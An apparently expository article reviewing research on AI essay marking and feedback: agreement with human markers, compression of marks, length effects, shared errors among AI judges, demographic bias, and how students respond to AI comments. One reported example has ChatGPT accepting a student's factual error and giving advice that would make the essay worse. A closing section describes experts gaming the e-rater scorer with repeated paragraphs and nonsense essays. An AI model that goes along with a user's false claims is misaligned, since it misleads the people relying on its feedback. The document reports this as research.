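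Detailed rubrics don't always improve agreement. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a prompt containing the full rubric with a short one that gave little more than the scale and the names of any qualities to be marked. When models gave each essay a single overall mark, the full rubric raised the best model's QWK from 0.53 to 0.60. When they marked several qualities separately, such as cohesion and grammar, the full rubric usually lowered agreement. The best QWK was 0.41 on a collection of essays marked for three qualities and 0.32 on one marked for six. Models were often harsher than people about grammar and conventions. Low agreement on separate qualities matters for feedback because a useful comment has to identify a particular weakness.

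### A thousand school essays and a word count

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) avoided many of these problems by giving 22 models the same essays and the same prompt. The 1,000 essays came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative writing by American students in grades 6 to 10. Eighteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Schools that aren't allowed to send student work to an outside company can use only models of this kind. Each model received the official rubric and one essay, but no marked examples.

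None of the open-weight models reached a QWK of 0.70. Their scores ranged from 0.268 to 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human raters on the same collection. Model size made little difference; a model with 31 billion parameters did about as well as one with 744 billion.

Adjacent agreement was much higher, at 82% to 95%, but most essays in this sample had human marks of 2, 3 or 4. The distribution of marks implies that a program giving every essay a 3 would come within a point of the human mark on 85% of them and match it exactly on 37%. The open-weight models matched it exactly on 36% to 49%.

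Rangel and Davalos also ran four proprietary models on the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, both close to the human figure. With so few essays, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps those of the best open-weight models. Given these results, we can't generalize from the open-weight scores to all language models, but we also can't conclude that the strongest models mark as well as people.

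Every open-weight model's marks were less spread out than the human marks. Together, the models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for humans. They gave an average of 4.0 to essays that humans marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans marked 1. Even Kimi K2.6, whose average mark was within 0.01 of the human average, had this narrower spread.

#### Length as a rival marker

Rangel and Davalos then built a marker that used only an essay's word count. They used 100 essays with human marks to set the word counts that separate one mark from the next, and applied those boundaries to the other 900. This marker reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than every open-weight model. It had an advantage because it was calibrated on 100 human marks and the models were not. But when Rangel and Davalos used the same 100 marks to rescale the models' output, the best single model reached only 0.538 and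 the average of the best three reached 0.621.

Combining the best three models with length worked better than either alone. In one run, the formula was:

s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39ℓ

Here m is the average of the three models' marks and ℓ is the natural logarithm of the word count. Five boundaries, also learned from the 100 essays, turn s into a mark. For a 610-word essay that all three models gave a 3, s is about 3.7, which is between the third and fourth boundaries (3.43 and 4.08), so the essay gets a 4. The human rater gave it a 5.

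The combination reached 0.758 with 100 human marks and 0.716 with 25. On essay questions not used to set the formula, it averaged 0.74. It did poorly on one of the seven questions, about car-free cities, where students wrote the longest essays and factoring in length made the marks worse.

The human raters' scores correlated more strongly with essay length than the models' scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.73 compared with a median of 0.42 for the models. A typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.8 points lower.

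There are two plausible explanations. Longer essays may develop their evidence more fully, and the models may give too little credit for this. Or the raters may have credited length itself, in which case the models were right to ignore it. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these, because adding a word count would raise QWK either way. Rangel and Davalos suspect that models that give length less weight may follow the rubric more closely, and they advise against using length for marks that matter.

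They also conclude that AI marking is limited by calibration, meaning how a model's judgement maps onto the human scale, rather than by the models' capacity. Their own figures only partly support this. Rescaling the three best models without length brought them to 0.621, and most of the further rise to 0.758 came from adding the word count, which carries extra information about how the raters marked that rescaling the models' own marks could not have supplied.

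### Three universities, three models and 27 prompts

University assignments are a harder test of AI marking because a mark depends on knowledge of the subject and can affect a student's degree. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. Staff had already marked them on the usual British scale from 0 to 100, where 70 or more is a First. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again in March 2026.

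Corsi and colleagues wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices:

- The prompt contained no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- It left out how common each grade was, or included this, or included it with an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle.
- It asked for a mark directly, or criterion by criterion, or after a choice of degree class.

They used 153 assignments to choose the most accurate prompt for each model, then tested the models on the other 608.

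| University | Best single model (QWK) | Average of the three models (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | GPT-5.4, 0.609 | 0.616 |
| Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.409 | 0.415 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.334 | 0.345 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so a Manchester department that chose its model based on the Cambridge results would have picked the one with the lowest QWK at Manchester.

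No prompt worked best everywhere either. Each of the three models had a different best prompt, and none of those prompts included the full rubric. Adding the full rubric made Gemini's marks 1.3 points less accurate on average and had almost no effect on the other two models. Telling the models not to bunch marks improved none of them and made Claude slightly worse. How well a prompt did at one university also barely predicted how well it did at another, though this may be partly due to chance, since the comparison used only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham. A department looking for its own best prompt would also struggle to tell real differences from chance unless it had far more marked work to test on.

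The models were also less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on work of the same standard. For assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points there and 2.4 at Cambridge. Differences in the mix of grades accounted for only about an eighth of the overall gap in accuracy. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or how consistently staff marked. Corsi and colleagues could not separate these causes because they had only one official mark for each assignment.

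#### Compression at the ends of the scale

All three models pulled their marks towards about 61. Their marks were close to staff marks for assignments that staff had given 60 to 64. Averaged across the models, however, marks were about 12 points too high for failing and third-class work (below 50) and about 12 points too low for First-class work. When staff marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points.

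The gap would narrow somewhat with any second marker. A very high mark is often due in small part to a generous marker, so a fresh reader will usually mark the assignment lower. If two markers use the same range of marks and their marks have a correlation of r, a 10-point gap in the first marker's marks becomes, on average, a gap of 10r points in the second's. Corsi and colleagues cite research on compulsory courses in a British psychology degree that found correlations between 0.47 and 0.93. With a second human marker, a 10-point gap would therefore shrink to roughly 5 to 9 points, much less than it shrank with the models.

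A constant error is easy to fix. Claude marked about four points too low, and adding 3.9 points to all its marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Its marks were also bunched too closely together, which is harder to fix. When Corsi and colleagues stretched them to match the spread of the human marks, QWK rose, but the average error went back up to 7.6, because stretching enlarges the mistakes along with the real differences between essays.

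This trade-off suggests that compression results partly from uncertainty. A marker who can't tell good work from average work can reduce their average error by giving marks near the middle of the scale. If so, telling a model to use the whole scale won't help much, which would explain why the instruction against bunching failed. *Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) had already found compression in two versions of ChatGPT, which marked 186 psychology essays. Both were more lenient than instructors on weak work and stricter on strong work.

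#### What the marks depend on

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including variety of vocabulary, sentence complexity, cohesion, errors and word count. Human marks correlated reliably with 5 of these features, and the average of the three models' marks correlated reliably with 20. They then condensed the features into six components. The components and the university together explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks, 32% to 37% in each model's marks and 38.5% in the models' average.

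Inconsistent marks are harder to predict, so a gap could appear even if staff and models valued the same qualities. The standard correction is to divide the explained share by the correlation between markers. With the lowest published correlation, 0.47, the explained share for staff marks rises from 11% to about 24%, still below the models' share. So the models probably depend more than staff on measurable features of the language.

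One component, sentence complexity and readability, predicted the AI marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks. This is a correlation, so the models may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany complex sentences. The pattern also differed by university. The AI average was more closely tied than the human marks to 27 of the 33 features at Cambridge and 29 at Manchester Metropolitan, but only 14 at Nottingham. Corsi and colleagues worry that students will learn to write for the model instead of the discipline, and that a marker swayed by style will be least useful once most students polish their prose with AI.

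### When models make the same mistakes

Universities often ask a second person to mark an assignment because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Averaging the marks of several AI models follows the same reasoning. In Corsi and colleagues' test, a weighted average was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model at all three universities. It was still useful because it gave nearly the best result without anyone having to know in advance which model to choose.

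Averaging added so little because the models tended to err in the same direction. All three marked below the human on 43.3% of assignments and above the human on 20.1%, for a total of 63.4%. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so on 18.8%. Running the same model again doesn't help either. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, the marks hardly changed.

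Agreement among the models was also a poor guide to whether their marks were right. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with staff. Rangel and Davalos found that models that agreed more with other models also agreed more with human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Because this compares models rather than essays, it means that a model that disagrees with all the others is probably a weak marker, not that an essay's mark is right when the models agree on it. For 36 essays in the same test, at least two-thirds of the models gave a mark two or more points away from the human mark. Humans had given most of these essays a 5 or 6.

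#### Could the staff have been wrong?

Corsi and colleagues define an error as a difference from the official mark. If that mark is too high, three accurate models will all seem to err in the same direction. Shared "errors" could therefore mean that the models detected something the marker missed.

The published figures allow a rough test. Suppose each model's mark reflects the true quality of the work plus an error of its own, and the same is true of each human marker. If all these errors are independent, the correlations should satisfy:

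r(model, human)² = r(model, model) × r(human, human)

At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' marks correlated with the staff's marks at about 0.37 on average, and the reported agreement among the three models implies a correlation of about 0.8 between any two of them. If the models shared no errors, the correlation between two human markers would have to be about 0.37² / 0.8 = 0.17. That is far below most published figures, though the research on psychology degrees found some optional courses where two markers' marks had no significant correlation. The same calculation for Cambridge gives 0.5 to 0.6, which is ordinary for human markers. Inconsistent human marking could therefore explain most of the disagreement at Cambridge, but the models at Manchester Metropolitan almost certainly shared errors, unless the marking there was exceptionally erratic.

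AI judges also share errors on tasks that come with a reference answer, where one teacher's inconsistency can't be the cause. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a way to express how much this matters. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry as much information as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors should have led to fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors.

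After Corsi and colleagues allowed for the human mark, their three markers' errors correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.78. By the formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent markers. The true number may be somewhat higher, because part of the correlation could again reflect real quality that the official mark missed.

### Marks for different groups of students

Errors that look small on average can affect some students more than others. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), by two researchers at ETS, tested GPT-4o on 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The model used the same six-point rubric as the human raters, and neither the model nor the raters knew the students' race or ethnicity. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, described the results from a draft.

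GPT-4o gave every group lower marks than the humans did, averaging 2.8 overall compared with 3.7. The difference was about 0.9 points each for White, Black and Hispanic students. It was about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the humans and 3.2 from GPT-4o, though they still had the highest average of any group. Johnson and Zhang could not explain why the difference was larger for Asian American students.

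One possible explanation is compression, since GPT-4o gave only three 6s where humans gave 732. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays in the collection, and their lead over the overall average shrank from 0.6 points in the human marks to 0.4 in GPT-4o's. Compression would shrink the lead of any group of strong writers. But it would also predict different losses for white, Black and Hispanic students if their human averages differed, and the reported losses were about the same. A better test would compare essays that had received the same human mark. If Asian American students still got lower AI marks than others, compression could not be the whole explanation.

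Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, got a different result from the same model. They gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each mark, along with the percentage of essays that usually earn that mark, and had it mark about 5,200 essays that had never been public. For Asian and Pacific Islander students, the average AI mark did not differ significantly from the average human mark, and the differences for other groups were small. GPT-4o still gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. The sample essays may have removed the extra loss, but the results may also differ because the two tests used different essays.

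Other evidence is also mixed. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) reports little difference in error between Asian and non-Asian writers for most of the models it tested, with gaps of up to 5% on two types of essay. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. When it gave an answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its marks for non-native writers were further from the human marks when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The inference may not have caused the error, because essays that are easy to recognise as non-native probably also contain more unusual language, which could affect the mark directly.

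The direction of bias varies between scorers. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS's older program, e-rater, tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than humans did on an English test. Some students may have memorised well-built but off-topic paragraphs, a problem that only the human markers detected. A school therefore can't correct for one scorer's bias with a rule of thumb taken from another.

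### If teachers disagree too

A natural objection to all this is that teachers are an unreliable standard. It is a good objection, and the published figures support it.

| Setting | Agreement between human markers |
|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 school essays | QWK 0.745 |
| British psychology degree, compulsory courses | Correlation 0.47 to 0.93 |
| University examination answers, marked blind by two people | Correlation 0.47 to 0.72 |
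| Trained raters in standardised language tests | Kappa 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two rows on universities come from older studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, and the last row comes from Li, Xiao and Mao. By these figures, some AI markers do respectably. The models' rank correlation with staff at Cambridge was up to 0.67, which is within the range for human markers, but at the other two universities it was near the bottom of that range or below it. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* bases that conclusion on a test in which GPT-4 and the examiners had closely matched instructions. In a 2024 study of 1,800 history and English essays, which The Hechinger Report covered in another article, the researcher Tamara Tate judged ChatGPT to be "roughly speaking, probably as good as an average busy teacher", but did not think it accurate enough for a high-stakes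 test or a final grade.

Human inconsistency also limits how closely an AI marker can agree with human markers. A perfect marker, whose marks always reflected the true quality of the work, would correlate with a single human marker at the square root of the correlation between two human markers. That is about 0.86 when two humans correlate at 0.745, but only 0.69 when they correlate at 0.47, which is just below the usual 0.70 threshold if one treats QWK as a correlation. A low figure can therefore reflect inconsistent human marking, which is why the 2012 guidelines compare a program's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans, as well as to a fixed threshold.

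But random disagreement among teachers can't explain consistent differences between teachers' and models' marks. It would not make the models' marks cluster around 61 while staff used a much wider range, or make one model's marks four points too low. Two teachers who differ at random will also sometimes correct each other's errors, which models with the same tendency can't do.

Patterns in the marks don't show whether the raters or the models are right. In Rangel and Davalos's test, the two clearly treated length differently, but we can't tell from the marks which treatment was better. High agreement doesn't show that the marks are right either, because a model can reach it by copying the raters' prejudices. If a teacher gives a single essay 65 and a model gives it 58, the disagreement shows only that at least one of the marks is wrong.

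Researchers can get closer to the correct mark for an essay by averaging the marks of more raters. Wilkens and colleagues assembled 961 French exam essays with at least nine raters each. If any two raters' marks correlate at 0.6, the averages of two separate panels of nine would correlate at about 0.93, because most individual quirks cancel out. If a model came closer to the panel's average than a typical rater did, there would be good reason to call it the better marker, provided the raters had not seen its marks and so could not defer to them. Averaging would not remove a prejudice that the raters share.

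Wilkens and colleagues also sort essays by how far the original two raters agreed, which separates two kinds of disagreement that a single QWK combines. If a model differs from the human mark mostly on essays where the raters were split, those essays may be hard to mark. Human inconsistency is a much weaker explanation when the model differs on essays that both raters gave the same mark.

Another approach is to create pairs of essays in which one is known to be better, as Huang, Wang and Hsieh did with their damaged copies. A marker that prefers the copy with scrambled grammar is wrong, regardless of how teachers would mark it. Such pairs test only the faults that someone thought to introduce, and they can't show whether a subtle, original essay deserves a 5 or a 6.

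## How do AI comments on essays differ from teachers' comments?

Language models tend to point out more problems than teachers do, in argument as well as in grammar. Students who revise with AI comments seem to improve their drafts about as much as those who revise with a teacher's. It is less clear whether models pick out the most important faults. Trained evaluators were much better at this than an early version of ChatGPT, and most newer studies don't measure it.

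### Four properties of a comment

An AI critic's output is more like a comment than a mark, and comments can go wrong in more ways than marks can. A comment can be false, trivial, or too vague for the writer to act on. A set of good comments can still miss the essay's most serious fault.

Suppose a student writes this paragraph:

> Our school should start at 9:30 instead of 8:30. Northgate School made this change two years ago, and it's exam results have gone up by 6%. At the other schools in the county, which kept the old start time, results went up by 9%. This proves that students learn more when they can sleep later.

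The paragraph reads smoothly, but its own figures count against its conclusion. Here are four comments that the student might get:

| Comment | True? | Important? | Can the student act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Include some statistics to support your claim." | No, the paragraph has two | – | – |
| "'It's' should be 'its'." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Analyse your evidence more deeply." | Yes | Yes, but it doesn't name the fault | Not easily |
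| "The schools that kept the old time improved more than Northgate did, so your figures count against a later start. Can you explain that, or find better evidence?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comment "Analyse your evidence more deeply" is true but useless. *Is AI feedback true but useless?*, by No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, illustrates the problem with a story from the education researcher Dylan Wiliam. A student had been told to make his scientific investigations more systematic. When Wiliam asked what he would do differently, the student said he didn't know, because if he had known how to be more systematic, he would have done it the first time.

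A student who got only the second and third comments would have received no false advice but would not know that the argument fails. AI researchers distinguish a critic's precision (the share of its comments that are true) from its recall (the share of the real faults that it finds). Precision is easier to measure because a reader can check each comment against the essay. To measure recall, someone must first find all the serious faults.

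### Early ChatGPT against trained evaluators

*Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students' writing* (Steiss et al., 2024) compares human and ChatGPT comments on 200 history essays by Californian students in grades 6 to 12. Sixteen evaluators, most with more than 15 years' experience teaching writing, had already commented on the essays after three hours of training, spending 20 to 25 minutes on each essay. The researchers then gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, the same essays, the students' reading material and a request for two or three pieces of specific, actionable feedback. Raters scored both sets of comments from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

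| Quality | Evaluators | ChatGPT | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an essential point that the student can work on next | 3.92 | 3.09 | 0.82 |
| Accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Gives clear directions | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.41 |
| Supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 | 0.32 |
| Refers to the criteria for the assignment | 3.40 | 3.64 | −0.22 |

The top three rows roughly match importance, truth and whether the student can act on the comment. None of the five rows measures what the comments left out. ChatGPT did better only at referring explicitly to criteria such as claims and evidence, which depends partly on word choice. For example, the comment "Add more evidence" refers to the criteria even when the essay already has plenty.

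The evaluators' biggest advantage over ChatGPT was in choosing what to raise. One example of a poor choice in the raters' guidelines is advice to address a counterargument before the essay has a clear claim. ChatGPT scored 1.5 points lower than the evaluators on this quality for the weakest essays, 0.6 lower for average ones and 1.2 lower for the strongest. AI marks are also furthest from human marks at the two ends of the scale.

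ChatGPT's accuracy fell as the essays got better, from 4.4 on the weakest to 3.3 on the strongest, while the evaluators' accuracy barely changed. This is probably because stock advice usually fits a weak essay but is often wrong for a strong one. The Hechinger Report noticed, for instance, that in one of the published examples ChatGPT advised a student to mention specific actions by the organisations behind the Montgomery bus boycott, when the essay already mentioned several.

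Another student wrote that the boycott succeeded because Rosa Parks handed out flyers. The human evaluator asked whether Parks had done this and suggested checking the source, which credits Jo Ann Robinson. ChatGPT had the source too, but it accepted the mistake and asked the student to explain what was on the flyers. That advice was clear and easy to follow, but it would have made the essay worse.

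The ratings have some weaknesses. The raters weren't told who had written which comments, but they could often tell from ChatGPT's tone or from notes the human evaluators had left in the text. They also agreed less about accuracy than about anything else, giving the same score 68% of the time. Few teachers have the evaluators' working conditions. At 20 to 25 minutes an essay, a teacher with 120 students would need 40 to 50 hours for one assignment. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the study is more useful as a guide to the kinds of mistake to look for than as a measure of how often current models make them.

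### Counting the problems

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) counts the problems that people and models found in the same 141 literature reviews, written by graduate students in English as a second language. Human assessors had scored each review on nine criteria, from the choice of sources to grammar, and could also comment on each criterion. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 then did the same task. Another language model listed each problem mentioned in all the comments.

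Multiplying the published averages by the nine criteria gives a rough total for each essay:

| Who commented | Problems per comment | Problems per essay |
|---|---|---|
| Three human assessors | 1.3 to 3.8 | 8 to 12 |
| Models, all nine criteria in one prompt | 2.1 to 2.4 | 19 to 22 |
| Models, one criterion at a time in one conversation | 5.0 to 6.6 | 45 to 59 |
| Models, a separate prompt for each criterion | 6.1 to 8.2 | 55 to 74 |

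The human totals are close together because the assessor who found 3.8 problems per comment commented on only 24% of the criteria. A problem that came up under two criteria counts twice in these totals.

The models named more problems than the teachers did, but the number depended heavily on how the models were prompted. GPT-4o named almost three times as many with separate prompts as with a single prompt on the same essays. Gemini named the most, about one for every 13 words of student writing. Some of these were surely worth raising, but a student who gets 74 criticisms of a 930-word review has to work out which ones matter, whereas a good teacher would choose the important ones before commenting.

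Wang and colleagues checked whether the comments were correct. When a comment included a specific correction, a model judged whether the problem was really in the essay and whether the correction was right. It usually answered yes more than 90% of the time, for both human and AI comments. They tested this checker by giving it corrections from other essays, and it rejected most of them. Spotting a correction that belongs to another essay is much easier than noticing that a plausible one is slightly wrong, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of accuracy. They acknowledge that their measure of quality is indirect and that a large manual evaluation is still needed.

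Their data also give a good reason not to judge comments by the number of problems they raise. They had another model, o1-mini, rate how helpful the comments on two of the criteria were. Across all the AI comments, the number of problems had a correlation of 0.64 with the helpfulness rating. But among comments produced by the same prompting method, the correlation was only −0.03, 0.09 or 0.23, depending on the method. Most of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from the difference between short and long comments, and o1-mini may have rated the long ones higher just for their length. The number of problems tied to a specific part of the essay was a better predictor of the rating, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.50.

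Developers who reward a critic for the number of faults it reports should therefore expect longer lists, and possibly more false alarms. False alarms are already a problem with AI critics that review code.

### Do AI comments favour grammar over argument?

People often complain that automated feedback focuses on grammar and ignores the argument. This was largely true of older programs, which based both their comments and their marks on counts of errors and missing essay parts.

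Wang and colleagues found that human assessors tended to write more than language models about technical matters (citation, grammar and academic vocabulary). With separate prompts, the models offered specific corrections on these matters about as often as the humans did, and offered more corrections on structure and the clarity of ideas. Wang and colleagues suggest that people comment less on ideas because such comments take more explaining. The extra explaining matters little for a model, because it doesn't get tired.

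However, the researchers asked the models about every criterion, so the result shows what the models can do when prompted on a topic, not what they would raise unprompted. The same limit applies to the FeedbackWriter trial in Michigan, where GPT-4o made suggestions about economics because the rubric covered economics.

The results may differ when students use the tools as they like. *Unpacking Online Feedback Uptake*, presented in April 2026, followed six undergraduates as they revised research papers. Their instructors' comments led to the most substantial and successful revisions, while AI mostly helped with style and individual sentences. Six students is a very small sample, and they used the AI while drafting, when they may have wanted help with sentences.

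Comments on content may also be less convincing than comments on form. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback*, had 45 computer science students ask ChatGPT for corrections to an argumentative report. The students rejected 45.9% of the feedback overall and 58.7% of the feedback on content. Students can reject a correct comment because they distrust the source, and these students knew that the comments came from ChatGPT. They can also reject one because acting on it would mean rethinking a whole section, which takes far more work than accepting a comma. The rejection rates are therefore not error rates, and without a matching figure for a teacher's comments, we can't tell whether 45.9% is high.

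The best test of newer models is *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026), though it used group projects, not essays. At the University of Padua, 47 groups of trainee primary teachers each designed a teaching project and revised it after feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each group to feedback from o4-mini, from DeepSeek R1 (both released in 2025) or from two instructors working together. The rubric covered matters of substance, such as whether the learning activities and the assessment fitted the objectives. The models had the rubric, the lecture slides and the course reading.

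All three sets of groups improved, with no significant difference between them. The same two instructors marked every project without knowing which feedback the group had received or whether they were reading the first or the final version. They might have recognised their own advice in a revised project, but that would have favoured the groups they had advised, so it can't explain why the AI feedback did as well. A bigger problem is that many final projects scored near the top of the 30-point scale, which makes it hard to detect an advantage for one kind of feedback.

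So the complaint doesn't hold as a general claim about models from 2025 on. Given a rubric and the course material, these models can give feedback on substance that helps about as much as an instructor's. The studies don't show whether a model given an open request such as "comment on my essay" would start with the argument, and none of them tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Better comments, similar revisions

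If AI comments are better than teachers' comments, students who get them should revise better. Farrokhnia, Latifi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*. They had 70 graduate students each write an argumentative essay and revise it after feedback, which was randomly assigned to come from a teacher, from AI with a plain request, or from AI with a prompt that made it reason step by step.

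They scored both the feedback and the essays with a rubric based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The model divides an argument into parts, including the claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the answer to possible objections. The paragraph about start times has a claim and evidence, but the reasoning that connects them fails.

The step-by-step prompt produced better feedback by this rubric than either the plain request or the teacher. But the students who received it did not improve their essays significantly more than the others, and the teacher's lower-rated feedback led to comparable gains. Farrokhnia and colleagues conclude that even good feedback helps only if students engage with it.

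That may well be right, but the rubric could also have overrated the AI's feedback. A comment that discusses every part of Toulmin's model might score well even if the essay had only one serious problem, while a teacher's comment that addressed only that problem might score lower but help just as much. The study was also small, with about 23 students in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side.

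Another randomised trial, *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, makes the similarity more believable. First-year students who got AI feedback revised an argumentative essay about as well as those who got a teacher's, and better than those who got none. Students also rated the two kinds of feedback about equally useful. The teacher's feedback motivated students more, apparently because it gave them a stronger sense of personal connection. The trial covered one essay at one institution, so it can't show whether the difference in motivation would affect students' later writing.

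A comment can also be easy to act on without teaching much. *Revising with Humans and AI* compared two classes of students learning English. Students who got AI feedback did better at revising their existing essays, and those who got teacher feedback did better on a new story. The classes may have differed in other ways, but the feedback could plausibly explain the results. The AI commented on many aspects of the writing, from content to word choice, which helps with the current draft. If a teacher raises fewer points, students may be more likely to remember them the next time they write.

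Even feedback that helps on average will seem to fail many students. In No More Marking's project, nearly 9,000 pupils aged 10 and 11 redrafted a piece of creative writing after receiving a mixture of human and AI feedback. The average mark rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, but only 64% of pupils got a higher mark the second time. Marks vary by chance, so the other 36% may not have got worse. If every pupil had improved by 0.2 standard deviations and the two marks had a correlation of about 0.84, chance alone would have given 36% a lower second mark. The average gain isn't clear evidence that the feedback helped either, because No More Marking reports no comparison with pupils who redrafted without it.

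### Asking readers which comments they prefer

Which feedback students prefer depends partly on who they think wrote it. *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* reports on a study of 457 people at EPFL, a Swiss university. Participants saw no difference in quality between human and AI feedback until they learned which was which, and then they lowered the AI's score or raised the human's. Only 60% had guessed the source correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

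*Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* tested the effect of the label alone by giving students identical feedback attributed to either a teacher or AI. Students who believed the feedback came from AI rated it lower, but they revised more, replacing text more often than those who believed it came from a teacher (d = 0.70). The AI label therefore made the feedback look less effective when judged by ratings and more effective when judged by the amount of revision. Neither measure shows whether the essays got better.

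Hiding the source removes this bias, but the more basic difficulty is that readers who couldn't see a fault in an essay can't easily tell that a set of comments has missed it, even if they can judge whether each comment is polite and clear. The student who thought that Rosa Parks handed out the flyers had no reason to dislike ChatGPT's question about them, which was friendly, specific and consistent with that belief. The human comment was less welcome because the commenter suggested that the essay's main claim might be wrong.

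Using teachers' comments as the standard doesn't solve this. No More Marking's *What kind of student feedback do teachers think is best?* points out that people often test AI by whether it can reproduce what professionals spend their time on, without asking whether that work was valuable. A model that imitates a teacher's comment, such as "analyse your evidence more deeply", would pass such a test whether or not the comment helps students.

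A better test would use essays whose serious faults are already known, either because a panel of experienced readers agreed on them or because someone planted them. Researchers could then count how many of those faults the comments identify, how many comments are false, and how many of the faults the student fixes in the next draft. For the paragraph about start times, a critic would get credit for noticing that the other schools improved more, but no extra credit for ten more remarks about style.

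## Can writers raise the score without writing better?

Writers who know what a scorer rewards can raise their marks without improving their essays. Experts raised their e-rater scores by repeating paragraphs, and later by submitting computer-generated nonsense. Ordinary test takers also try to raise their marks this way, mostly with memorised text, though testing companies don't publish how often. Language models' scores depend less on length than human markers' scores do, so padding probably raises marks less than it used to. We have much less evidence about what else might raise a language model's scores.

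### Experts against e-rater

ETS tested e-rater for weaknesses before using it to help mark the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to trick the program. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each question, they wrote one essay they expected e-rater to overrate and one they expected it to underrate. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, also marked the 63 essays on the GRE's six-point scale.

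Of the 30 essays meant to get too high a mark, 26 did. Powers and colleagues counted any gap between e-rater's mark and the readers' average, so the total includes six essays whose marks were only half a point too high. A gap that small can arise when the readers differ by a point and e-rater's mark matches the higher one. The other 20 essays got at least one point too many, and eight of those got at least two. Writers had less success getting marks that were too low, which worked in 10 of 24 attempts.

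The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs, either word for word or with a few key words changed and the sentences reordered. Other successful essays rambled or argued badly but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

Some of these essays might have scored too high even without tricks, because a scorer that bunches its marks in the middle overrates weak essays. Powers and colleagues had no weak essays written in good faith for comparison. But bunching can't explain the most successful attempts. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), e-rater gave a 6 to some essays that human readers marked very low.

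E-rater agreed much less with human readers when writers knew how it worked. On those writers' essays, its marks correlated with the two readers' marks at only 0.42 and 0.37, while the readers' marks correlated with each other at 0.82. On ordinary GRE essays, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that a later version agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.80, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 between two humans. The comparison between the two sets of essays is rough because the e-rater versions differ.

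ETS responded by adding flags for this kind of repetition. Later versions of e-rater send such essays straight to human markers, as Powers and colleagues note.

### Essays without meaning

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, objected that e-rater ignored whether an essay was true or made sense. In an early test reported by TIME, his essay blamed the cost of college on greedy teaching assistants with private jets and film roles, and e-rater gave it the highest possible mark. Supporters of automated scoring replied that expert writers could fool the software but students could not. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that he then decided to try fooling it with something less intelligent than any student, another computer program.

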